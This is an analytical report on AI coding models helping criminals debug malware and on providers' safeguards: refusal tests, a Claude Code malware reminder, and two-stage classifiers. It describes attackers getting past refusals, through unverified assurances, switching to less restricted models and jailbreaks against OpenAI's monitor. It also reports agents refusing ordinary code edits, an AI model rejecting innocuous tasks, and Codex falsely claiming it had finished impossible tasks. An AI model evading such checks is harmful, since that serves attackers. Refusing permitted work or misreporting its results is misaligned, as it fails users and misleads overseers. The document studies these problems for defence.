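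The developer used a new account for each small improvement, and several of these improvements were repairs. One conversation was about a web request that kept failing, which is an everyday problem for honest programmers. Another was about faulty code meant to notify the attacker whenever the malware infected a new victim. OpenAI's investigators knew what that code was for because they had connected the accounts. Given only the code, a model might have classified it as a routine alert.

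OpenAI mentions no refusals in this case. It found the accounts through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which it doesn't explain, then banned them and worked with the site hosting the malware to take it down. Some copies had reached VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, but OpenAI saw no evidence that the malware had spread widely. The company thinks the developer's use of ChatGPT helped it catch the operation early.

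OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes accounts that the company linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The users were working on programs to steal passwords, a remote-access trojan (malware that lets an attacker control a victim's computer) and ways to hide malware from antivirus software. Some requests needed deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others were for chores such as generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications.

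The model refused direct requests for exploits and keyloggers, but it supplied what OpenAI calls "building-block code", which the users probably assembled into malware. They returned to the same code in several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign that they were still developing it.

OpenAI describes some of these pieces as "not inherently malicious", which is fair for many of them, but it also lists working code that appeared to be for stealing saved passwords and cryptocurrency. A program that reads saved passwords can have an honest use, such as moving them to a new browser, but there are fewer honest reasons for it to also send them to somebody else. Without seeing the conversations, outsiders can't judge how clear the purpose was when the model agreed to help.

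OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes two more groups. Korean-language users debugged scripts for extracting saved passwords. A Chinese-language group, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, asked for fixes to code that controls infected computers. OpenAI considered this group technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, its members discussed the finer points of encryption but protected their messages with a single fixed key. According to OpenAI, they mostly wanted "incremental efficiency", including "quicker adjustments when something failed".

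In all three of the October cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers abilities beyond what was publicly available. This is a reasonable standard when someone asks how a type of attack works, but a poor one when someone asks for help fixing malware. A public tutorial on password stealers can't find the mistake in one particular criminal's code. DarkSide needed no new technique to correct its ransomware, yet the correction meant that later victims could no longer use the free recovery tool.

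OpenAI states that it cannot independently verify what users did outside its service, so it often doesn't know whether a repaired program worked or harmed anyone. Its evidence also covers only the users it catches. A criminal who asked for one ordinary bug fix and never returned would probably go unnoticed.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, a Talos researcher told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). The files came from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so they covered customers of several AI companies. Some also showed what the attackers did with the tools' output.

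Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't give its size. It sorts the activity into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and looking for vulnerabilities, then describes ten cases chosen to cover a broad range. It doesn't report an overall refusal rate or what share of the work was ordinary coding or debugging.

Several of the cases involved a lot of routine repair. One user ran a bulk-mail operation that tested whether millions of old or third-party addresses still worked. The user understood email well but not programming, and would tell the model to "figure out what is exactly wrong" when something broke. The system that proves where an email comes from failed throughout the recorded period, and a dashboard crashed because it kept using more memory. According to Talos, in a substantial share of the sessions the model was troubleshooting problems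 that its own earlier changes had caused.

Another user secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. The recovered conversations were mostly about running servers. In one, the user asked why a login service was returning an error. Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly connected the model to the mining software, so the criminal's daily use of a model is not enough reason to credit it with the whole operation.

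In the case closest to malware repair, a user who understood little about programming wanted to overwhelm websites with traffic, and the model supplied a basic tool. When the user complained that the devices meant to send the traffic weren't connecting properly, the model kept working on the tool. It began to object as the user's aims became clearer, but by then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

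Talos counts this as a failure of the model's safeguards because the model objected after the user already had a working tool. But the user still wanted changes, and getting them became a constant struggle. Malware needs maintenance like any other software, so a late refusal can hinder an attacker who can't maintain it alone, though it would matter much less to an experienced programmer.

Refusals were inconsistent in other cases. A Portuguese-speaking user's model refused to run an exploit against a live website or produce a form for stealing passwords, but in other conversations it helped with attempts to guess passwords. Talos found that a short, unverified assurance often changed a model's answer. When one model refused to look for flaws in an app, the user switched to a less restricted model, which complied.

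Talos couldn't always tell whether the people in the logs were attackers. One appeared to be a legitimate researcher looking for flaws within limits set by a company. Talos couldn't tell whether others were working for a client or lying to the model, even though its analysts could read long conversations and inspect the resulting files. A model has far less context when it receives a single request.

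The logs also overrepresent careless attackers, because careful ones are less likely to leave such files exposed. This could make attackers as a group look less skilled than they are. Refusals may be underrepresented too, because someone who gave up after the first one would have left little for Talos to find, while someone who persuaded a model to help could have left weeks of work.

### Counting AI-linked malware

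For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied finished malware instead of conversations. It collected 405 files from the company's malware-analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, then searched for them in records from customers' computers, excluding test systems. Twelve of the files (3%) appeared in those records.

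Unit 42 used a broad definition of AI-linked malware. A file qualified if AI was part of how it worked, part of how attackers delivered it or just part of its branding. Even a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could qualify because its filename contained "ChatGPT". The 12 files found on customers' computers had quite different connections to AI:

| Malware | Files | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
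| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers thought a language model had helped write it |
| Fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 classed it as a malicious imitation of an AI application |
| Oyster, which gives attackers remote access | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write installers of this kind |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | It arrived through a series of steps that involved AI |
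| Fake component of a security product | 1 | It arrived alongside lures that used AI branding |

(The article's text mentions seven versions of FunkSec, but its list of files has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.)

FunkSec went through seven versions in six days, which Unit 42 also sees as a sign of help from a language model. The pace alone is weak evidence, because a programmer can easily produce several versions of a program in one day without AI.

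All 12 qualified for reasons other than debugging help from a model. It is hard to see how analysts could identify a file that had such help, because a corrected line of code usually looks the same whoever corrected it. The ScopeCreep malware, for example, may have contained no sign that ChatGPT had helped repair it. A collection of AI-linked files will therefore tend to include programs with obvious AI features or branding and miss ordinary malware that a model has improved.

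Much of the collection consisted of demonstrations by researchers or files that companies had submitted to test their own defences, and nobody had aimed these at a victim. The ratio of 12 to 405 therefore does not measure how often attacks succeed, but it does show that not every AI-linked file in a public collection is a real attack.

The study doesn't measure harm either, because it counts files, not victims. The fake recipe app counts as one file, but it reached more than 50 organisations and set off 9,600 alerts. But Unit 42 reports that its products blocked every file that would have reached a customer, so the 12 files may have done no damage on customers' machines. The study can't show what they did on computers without the company's software.

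The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025. They were more than a year old when Unit 42 published the study, so they provide little evidence about the coding agents of 2026. Unit 42 also identified files by a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. If an attacker had a model modify the malware for each victim, each version would have a new fingerprint, and a search for known files would miss it.

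*Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an intrusion in June 2026. The attacker had used it to list the users and computers on a victim's network. The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which Huntress interpreted as a sign that someone had pasted error messages into a language model until the script worked. The attacker had also left in a made-up server name that the model had apparently supplied as an example. Huntress had no chat log to confirm this, but the evidence is fairly convincing. The script was unlikely to appear again in the same form.

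Another security company, Arctic Wolf, found that 39% of the AI-assisted malware it analysed had gone undetected by antivirus products that look for known code. This is compatible with Unit 42's finding that existing defences work, because Unit 42's products also monitor what programs do and can therefore detect a new script that is not on any list of known malware.

### Agents that rebuild malware

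In the 2025 cases, a person generally took each problem to the model. More recent reports describe attackers who have handed more of the process to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude to maintain a collection of malware. AI agents checked whether security products were detecting the malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until the detections stopped.

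This is much the same loop as the calendar repair, with detection by a security product as the failing test. The operators intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and found that the group had stolen large amounts of data. Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware or how long each new version escaped detection, so readers can't tell how much the rebuilding contributed to the thefts.

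Claude also helped with exploits. A French-speaking activist used it to develop and debug an exploit in a single session, then successfully used the exploit against at least four websites. A Chinese-speaking group's agents edited exploit code and tested it on copies of security products until it worked. The operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable or Mythos models.

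Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, a category that doesn't separate repairing malware from writing it. Only 54 had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, so preparation was far more common than this kind of live attack work.

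Guru and colleagues included an account among the 832 only if they had enough detail to classify what its user had done, so the accounts aren't a random sample of attackers, or even of banned attackers. This rule probably favours people who used Claude heavily over those who wanted one quick repair.

Google can combine evidence from its Gemini models with investigations of actual break-ins, which in principle makes it easier to trace code from a conversation to a victim. Its reports have become steadily more alarming. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found in February that AI was making attackers more productive at developing malware, among other tasks. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of Google's findings, lists debugging among the ways state-backed groups used Gemini.

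By September, Google was describing systems of agents that could troubleshoot their own failures. According to CyberInsider, one financially motivated attacker used such a system to build and launch, in less than six hours, a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials. Nobody knows how long the attacker would have needed without AI. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group again reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work with little supervision.

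### Saving time or supplying skill

Anthropic uses the word "uplift" both for how much a model improves an attacker's abilities and for "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". These can differ, since a model could greatly improve a criminal's programming without the criminal attacking anyone, or it could make a small repair to ransomware that then harms thousands of people.

One common view is that coding models mainly save time for malware developers who could already do the work. The ScopeCreep developer knew how Windows worked internally, and OpenAI thought the developer was using ChatGPT to go faster. Huntress said of its case that "AI isn't changing the game", because the attacker had followed a familiar plan. Unit 42 wrote in 2026 that incidents involving AI were still a very small percentage of the threats it tracked, though it would have missed most cases in which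 a model only helped with debugging.

Others argue that models let novices do work that used to require an expert. Anthropic wrote in its September report that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is probably the French-speaking activist who, apparently alone, gained access to at least 14 organisations and built a search engine for stolen personal data. Huntress also thinks that AI lowers the barrier to entry for cybercrime, despite its remark about the game.

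However, someone who works alone isn't necessarily a novice. Anthropic's report describes the activist's work in detail but not the activist's skills before using Claude. The Chinese-speaking group included two undergraduates, but they are weak support for the second view because both were studying at a school of computer engineering and one had already interned at a security company.

Talos partly agrees with each view. It found that novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but they struggled to improve them, while skilled users built much more capable systems. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can add. But Talos seems to have judged skill at least partly from the same logs and programs it used to judge results. Someone who built an impressive system with a model's help would tend to look skilled, so the method may account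 for some of the relationship between skill and results.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. When they removed technical skill from the score, skill's correlation with the remaining score was only 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. This suggests that less skilled users could also be dangerous. It doesn't show that Claude made them dangerous, because the score doesn't compare what they did with what they could have done alone. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

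The cases in the Talos logs point to a third group that neither view describes well, people who are better at running operations than at programming. The bulk-mail operator knew how to send email but programmed poorly. The cryptocurrency miner could manage servers but wrote weak code. Talos judged that a French-speaking user was better at running an intrusion than at writing software. That user turned public research on a vulnerability into a system for stealing passwords and source code, had a list of 9,180 internet-facing systems, and collected data from 54 of them.

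People like these already know how to commit the crime but lack a programmer. If they are common, coding models could create many capable attackers without turning complete beginners into experts. The models' ability to repair code would then be especially important, because these people can describe what their software should do and notice when it fails, but can't find the fault themselves. Three cases from exposed logs are far too few to establish how common such people are.

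Saving attackers time is not necessarily less dangerous than giving them new abilities. Novices might gain more ability from a model than experienced attackers do, but still do less harm with it. When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers normally lose some time changing it. If agents can make the change within minutes, an experienced group could keep its malware working against defences that would previously have delayed it for days.

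### What would settle the argument

Deciding between the two views requires a comparison with what the same kinds of people could do without a model, and none of these records includes one. Researchers could give experienced programmers and beginners a broken but harmless program structured like malware, then let half of each group use a coding model.

Suppose that, without a model, nine in ten experienced programmers could repair the program within a week, but only one in ten beginners could. If models mainly save time, the experienced programmers might finish in a day with a model, while few beginners would succeed even with one. If models supply missing skill, the beginners' success rate might rise to seven in ten. Both effects could occur, and the experiment would show their relative size. Adding people who can run servers or send bulk email but can't program would test the third possibility.

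An experiment like this can't show what criminals do in practice, where they have to deploy the malware and avoid arrest. Detailed logs would help, because researchers could count how often the user identified the fault and how often they described only the symptom and left the model to find the cause. To avoid the circularity in Talos' judgements, researchers would also need evidence of each user's skill from before they started using AI, such as earlier malware.

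Account bans might also help show whether a user depended on the model to develop malware. After a ban, a user who could already do the work should continue, but more slowly, while one who depended on the model should stop or produce much worse malware. To use this evidence, an AI company would have to work with security firms that could recognise later versions of the same malware. Users might also move to another company's model, and their malware would then keep improving whether or not they had depended on the first one.

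## Safeguards in training and instructions

An AI company usually bans an account only after its model has already helped the user. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests and add written instructions to the text it reads while it works. Both safeguards depend on the model's own judgement, unlike the separate filters that produced nearly all the refusals in CyberDualEval.

Training affects all of a model's answers, but changing it takes time. A developer can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but the effect depends on how the model interprets the new wording. In 2026, users found that one ambiguous instruction had led coding agents to refuse to edit ordinary software.

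### How OpenAI taught Codex to refuse

Before releasing Codex in May 2025, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. That training carried over to some coding tasks, so the models would also decline to build a website for selling the drugs. Malware was harder to address because honest programmers use many of the same techniques. OpenAI therefore wrote a more detailed malware policy for codex-1, the model behind Codex, and created training data to match.

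An automated process generated the synthetic data, which consisted of requests, pieces of code and working environments for the agent, all involving situations in which malware might come up. Including code and environments was sensible because a request to fix a crash reveals little by itself, and the model may have to notice what the surrounding files are for.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse some high-risk requests and to answer others with only background or defensive information. The model was supposed to help with dual-use requests without refusing or hedging too much. The training also included borderline cases and attempts to get around the policy.

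OpenAI then measured codex-1's refusal rate on two sets of requests, treating higher as better. The model scored 0.97 on a large synthetic set and 0.98 on a "golden set" compiled by the company's policy experts. Treating higher as better is odd for the synthetic set, because it included ambiguous and dual-use prompts. If the model was supposed to help with some of these, refusing them should have counted against it. OpenAI may have left those prompts out of the calculation, but if it didn't, a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

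OpenAI had warned that safeguards could get in the way of legitimate work on the core of an operating system, but it did not publish how often codex-1 refused such work. It also gave no malware scores from before the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. It did give before-and-after figures for another problem in the same release, which was that Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. Training raised the share of cases in which it correctly reported failure from 15% to 85%.

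### Perfect scores

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (September 2025) reports that the next Codex model, GPT-5-Codex, refused every request in the golden set, for a perfect score of 1. It no longer includes the synthetic set. OpenAI used the same training approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) again reports a score of 1.

Once two models have perfect scores, the test can't show which is safer. Even the improvement from 0.98 to 1 is hard to interpret, because OpenAI didn't publish the size of the golden set. The difference could be one request out of 50 or 20 out of 1,000. If the set contained 100 requests, a model that refused them all could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. That estimate assumes the requests are a random sample of what attackers ask, but OpenAI's experts chose them.

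Experts who write a test of malware refusals will presumably choose prompts they recognise as being about malware. The ScopeCreep developer, who was building a password stealer, asked ChatGPT why a web request kept failing. Nobody would include that question in the test without knowing who had asked it. A model could therefore refuse every prompt in the test and still fix this developer's malware.

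OpenAI also relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Codex-1 had no internet access while it worked, so it couldn't attack a website itself. By September 2025, users could run Codex on their own computers, allow it internet access and approve commands outside the sandbox. These options made the agent more useful, but they left more to the model's judgement. (The sandbox had never prevented malware repair, since a user could simply take the corrected code away.)

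### From malware to "cyber safety"

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, replaced the section on harmful tasks with one on "cyber safety". Under the new policy, the model was to be as helpful as possible on cybersecurity and education, but to either refuse requests for practical guidance on abuse or steer the user away from it. Malware creation was now one example of abuse, alongside stealing credentials and combining several exploits into one attack.

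OpenAI dropped the warning about operating systems and instead acknowledged that defenders need some of the same techniques and tools as attackers, including "malware tooling", to check patches, respond to incidents and train staff. This is closer to the real difficulty than the earlier warning, which was about honest work that only resembles malware development.

OpenAI also switched from reporting a refusal rate to measuring how often the model complied with the policy, using data that did not overlap with the model's training set. This is a better measure in principle, because it can count refusing a permitted request as a mistake. GPT-5.2-Codex did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Thinking, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models. OpenAI reported a minimal loss of helpfulness on harmless security requests and a small one on high-risk dual-use requests. It was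 therefore checking how the safeguard affected legitimate users, though only in security work.

In the same document, OpenAI conceded that technical safeguards might not be enough as models improved, because attack and defence often look very similar. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, which in internal tests had found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol across code and many other subjects, and reported that Astra was safer on unsafe requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

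Outsiders have little chance to check how well the training worked, because Astra's filters tend to block a risky request before the model starts on it, as they did in CyberDualEval. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of a related set of tests, its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", a caution that also applies to a perfect score on a golden set.

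### Anthropic's Claude Code test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports test results for malicious and legitimate requests side by side. Half of the 122 prompts break Anthropic's rules, for example by asking for malware, code to overwhelm a website with traffic, or software to monitor someone without consent. The other half are sensitive but permitted, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities or analyse the output of a security test.

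Each model ran as a Claude Code agent with the standard tools and attempted every prompt ten times. Anthropic turned off the additional safeguards it may use in its products, so the results mostly reflect the model's own behaviour.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
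| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 attempts at malicious prompts. It differed from Mythos 5 by about two attempts, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 100 attempts, but a few prompts could explain most of that gap because the ten attempts at each prompt are not independent. If Opus 5 always complied with four prompts that Mythos 5.1 always refused, those four would account for almost the whole difference.

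These scores are lower than OpenAI's, but they don't show that Claude is less safe than Codex, because each company wrote its own prompts to match its own policies, and Anthropic's prompts may be harder. A test on which models score 90% is also more informative than one on which they all score 100%, because it can show a new model doing better or worse.

Opus 5 was the most helpful of the four models on permitted requests and the most willing to comply with malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that of the models compared, Opus 5.5 also helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, from a few months earlier, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

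Some models seem to be better than others at distinguishing malicious requests from permitted ones, so developers may be able to reduce wrongful refusals without letting more malicious requests through. Mythos 5 refused malicious requests as often as Sonnet 5 did and completed more of the permitted ones.

Ordinary users may not benefit from Opus 5.5's willingness to help. With Anthropic's filters on, it rejected most of the safe requests in CyberDualEval. The two tests use different requests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that when a security researcher has trouble with Opus 5.5, the filters are a more likely cause than the model's training.

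A model's refusal rate in Claude Code also predicts little about what it does elsewhere. A separate test measured how often models refused harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission, while operating a computer. Opus 5 refused the most, at 93.75%, and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, although Mythos 5.1 had refused more than Opus 5 in Claude Code. In a broader automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

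Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as moderately more capable than their predecessors. Comparing models over longer periods is difficult because Anthropic updates its tests and the scores of older models change from one system card to the next. An earlier Anthropic card listed a separate "agentic coding" test of malicious use that the September card omits.

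### What instructions add

Anthropic ran the Claude Code test with the product's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's conversation. It reports no results for Mythos 5.1 without that prompt. The 90.3% therefore reflects both training and instructions, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

The same system card compares results with and without a system prompt for some other subjects. On requests that could encourage disordered eating, the model gave harmless answers 95.69% of the time without a system prompt and 99.43% with the one used in Anthropic's chat app. It refused none of the harmless questions either way. That prompt includes an instruction to avoid precise figures about diet when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating. On longer conversations about elections, the score was 90% without the system prompt and 88% with it,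 a difference well within the margin of error. Instructions apparently help a good deal with some problems but not with others.

For malicious code, the best evidence still comes from Saha and colleagues, who tried instructing models to check for harm. The instruction worked on most models, but the team never tested it on legitimate projects. Claude Code's users ended up doing something close to that missing test.

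### The malware reminder

In April 2026, Claude Code users reported problems with a reminder that the software attached to files as the model read them. The reminder told the model to consider whether the file was malware. It allowed the model to analyse malware but forbade it to improve "the code".

A criminal who wants a bug fixed has no need to mention malware, so the first sign of it may be in a file that the agent opens halfway through the job. By then, an instruction given at the start of the session might have little influence. Attaching the reminder to the file made sense because the model reads it together with the evidence.

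The wording was ambiguous. Anthropic presumably meant that the model should not improve malware, but the ban didn't clearly depend on whether the model had found any, so "the code" could also mean whatever code was in the file. An agent that read it that way could conclude that a calendar program was harmless and still refuse to fix its leap-year bug.

Users described this in an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, titled "Regression: malware reminder on every read still causes subagent refusals". A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job. The person who posted the issue to Hacker News (*Regression*) had encountered the problem while using Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service, to write code for work. Every time an agent read a file, it spent time checking for malware, found none, then concluded that it wasn't allowed to write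 any code and stopped. Anthropic charged for each of these sessions.

This mistake differs from those that Campbell and colleagues recorded, in which models seemed to misread defenders' requests as attacks. Here the agent had judged the file correctly and refused anyway, so training it to recognise malware more accurately would not have helped.

Sub-agents were probably more likely to misread the reminder because they had less context showing that editing was allowed. The main agent's context usually includes the user's request, a discussion of the plan and perhaps several edits, which suggests that Anthropic didn't intend to ban all editing. A sub-agent may start with only a short assignment. If it then reads ten files, it sees the reminder ten times, and the apparent ban can easily outweigh one sentence asking for a change.

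A sub-agent also can't easily ask the user what to do. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped checking those files. But someone running an unattended agent might discover the refusal only when the work came back unfinished. This explanation fits the reports, but nobody has published a test comparing main agents and sub-agents on the same files.

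A badly worded constraint could cause more problems in a model that follows instructions more faithfully. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, which is normally an improvement. But a model that followed such a constraint less strictly might have inferred what Anthropic meant and completed the task.

The person who posted the issue wrote that Anthropic had apparently addressed the problem before only because of a Hacker News discussion. The word "regression" in the title means that users thought an old fault had returned, so any earlier fix had either stopped working or never covered every case.

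The simplest fix would be to say explicitly that the ban applies only if the file is malware and that the agent should otherwise carry on as normal. Anthropic's instruction about diet already works this way. Another commenter suggested running the check separately and, if the file passed, returning the agent to the point before the check, so that it would have no leftover instruction to misread. With either change, users would still pay for a malware check on every file. One commenter guessed that a check thorough enough to be useful would at least double the processing, and another compared the reminder to an insurance policy that customers pay for but that protects Anthropic.

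These complaints show that the safeguard could block work unrelated to security, a problem the published tests were not designed to find. They can't show how common the refusals were, because people who had no trouble with the reminder had little reason to join the discussion, and nobody reported how many sessions had failed.

### Refusals of ordinary repairs

Most of the code people ask models to fix has nothing to do with security. Anthropic's Claude Code test has no category for these ordinary fixes, because even its permitted prompts are about sensitive subjects. OpenAI's golden set measures only refusals of malware requests. A model could score 99% on Anthropic's permitted requests and still refuse to edit a calendar after reading a confusing reminder. Anthropic mentions the system prompt in its description of the test, but not file reminders or sub-agents.

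Standard coding benchmarks usually count a refusal as a failed task, so their scores can hide refusals of ordinary work. If an added instruction had made Claude Code refuse to fix four of the 200 ordinary bugs that Lin and colleagues gave it, its score would have fallen by at most two percentage points, which the researchers could easily have attributed to chance. They would have easily noticed the four refusals by reading the agent's answers.

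Before deploying a new instruction, a developer could have the agent try to fix the same set of ordinary bugs with and without it, and report the refusals separately. The set would have to be large to catch rare refusals. If an instruction made an agent refuse one ordinary repair in 1,000, a test with 61 prompts would have about a 6% chance of including at least one such repair. The developer would need about 3,000 different repairs to raise that chance to 95%.

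## Classifiers, account monitoring and verified access

An instruction such as the malware reminder helps only if the model interprets it correctly, so providers also run safeguards outside the model. Classifiers check requests and answers. Reviewers can look at everything an account has asked for, and providers can verify customers' identities before giving them access to riskier capabilities.

### Where repair falls in Anthropic's categories

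In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what it wanted Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block. The list sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, and each includes something a person fixing software might do.

| Category | What Anthropic intends | Examples close to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Allow | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, taking malware apart to see how it works |
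| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find |
| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts | Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss, developing exploits |
| Prohibited | Block | "Malware development, improvement, modification, or debugging" |

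Debugging appears in both the benign and prohibited categories, so the classifier has to identify which program the user is debugging. Anthropic justifies the prohibited category by arguing that what it covers helps attackers far more than defenders. That is true of ransomware as a whole, but a fix for damaged large files is as useful to a backup company as to an extortionist.

Some legitimate work also falls between the list's categories. A malware analyst may have to modify a sample to get it to run in isolation. If a company pays a ransom and the decryption program it receives crashes, it has a good reason to want the program fixed, even though criminals wrote it.

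The line between low-risk and high-risk vulnerability finding moves as other companies' models improve. This makes sense, because blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw achieves little if many other models can find it. But it makes the classifier hard to predict, because a programmer who asks for a general check of some code can't know in advance whether other models would miss the flaws in it.

### How the classifiers work

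Anthropic describes a two-stage system for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that appears to concern cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines the conversation. The two results together determine whether the system blocks it. Anthropic trained this second model on forbidden exchanges, simulated jailbreaks and attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

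Screening by topic can miss requests to repair malware. The ScopeCreep developer's question about a failing web request was not obviously about security, so a system like this might never have sent it to the second stage.

OpenAI built a similar two-stage monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex and published some error rates. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of security-related content. It tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. Recall is the share of risky items that the monitor caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

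| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the answers it flagged were therefore acceptable. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred false alarms to misses. Neither figure applies to ordinary traffic, where most requests are easier to classify and few are harmful.

Testers trying to defeat the monitor often succeeded. In 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that it should have blocked but didn't. A separate search of 1,375 hours produced six jailbreaks that worked on every test request, and AISI found a widely effective one in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that such jailbreaks take effort to find and that anyone who used one would still face account monitoring.

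### The safety margin

A provider can tune a classifier to flag more or fewer requests. Suppose it scores every request from 0 to 100 by how suspicious the request looks, and the provider blocks everything at or above a threshold. The scores below are invented.

| Request | Actual purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why a web request fails | Weather app | 3 |
| Find out why a web request fails | Password stealer | 3 |
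| Patch a known flaw in an order page | Online shop | 30 |
| Stop an encryption function damaging large files | Backup tool | 40 |
| Stop an encryption function damaging large files | Ransomware | 40 |
| Explain what a captured piece of malware does | Defence | 55 |
| Turn a published patch into an exploit | Attack | 75 |
| Fix a program in a folder that contains a ransom note | Ransomware | 95 |

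Four of these requests are harmful and four are harmless. A miss is a harmful request that gets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that the provider blocks.

| Block scores of at least | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 35 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

On these numbers, lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 catches no more harmful requests and wrongly flags the malware analyst's harmless one. But it adds a safety margin, which is useful because scores are unreliable and attackers try to lower them. If someone disguises the exploit request so that it scores 52, a threshold of 50 still catches it, while a threshold of 60 misses it.

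Anthropic gives the same two reasons for its margin. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise misjudge, and it limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, many of which get only probably harmless requests past the classifier.

The margin helps much less with repair requests. The two encryption requests have the same score, so the provider can't block the ransomware developer without also blocking the backup programmer. To block the password stealer's developer, it would have to block everything. In real traffic, blocking one ransomware developer would mean blocking many backup programmers, because many more people write backup tools than ransomware.

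In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the cyber abilities of its most capable models, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. Days later it released Fable 5 with a much larger margin than any earlier model had. A large margin allows a company to release a model whose safeguards are strong but not yet precise, but it also means that users have more harmless requests refused. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic then added a classifier in response to a report by Amazon researchers, which made false alarms more common in routine coding and debugging.

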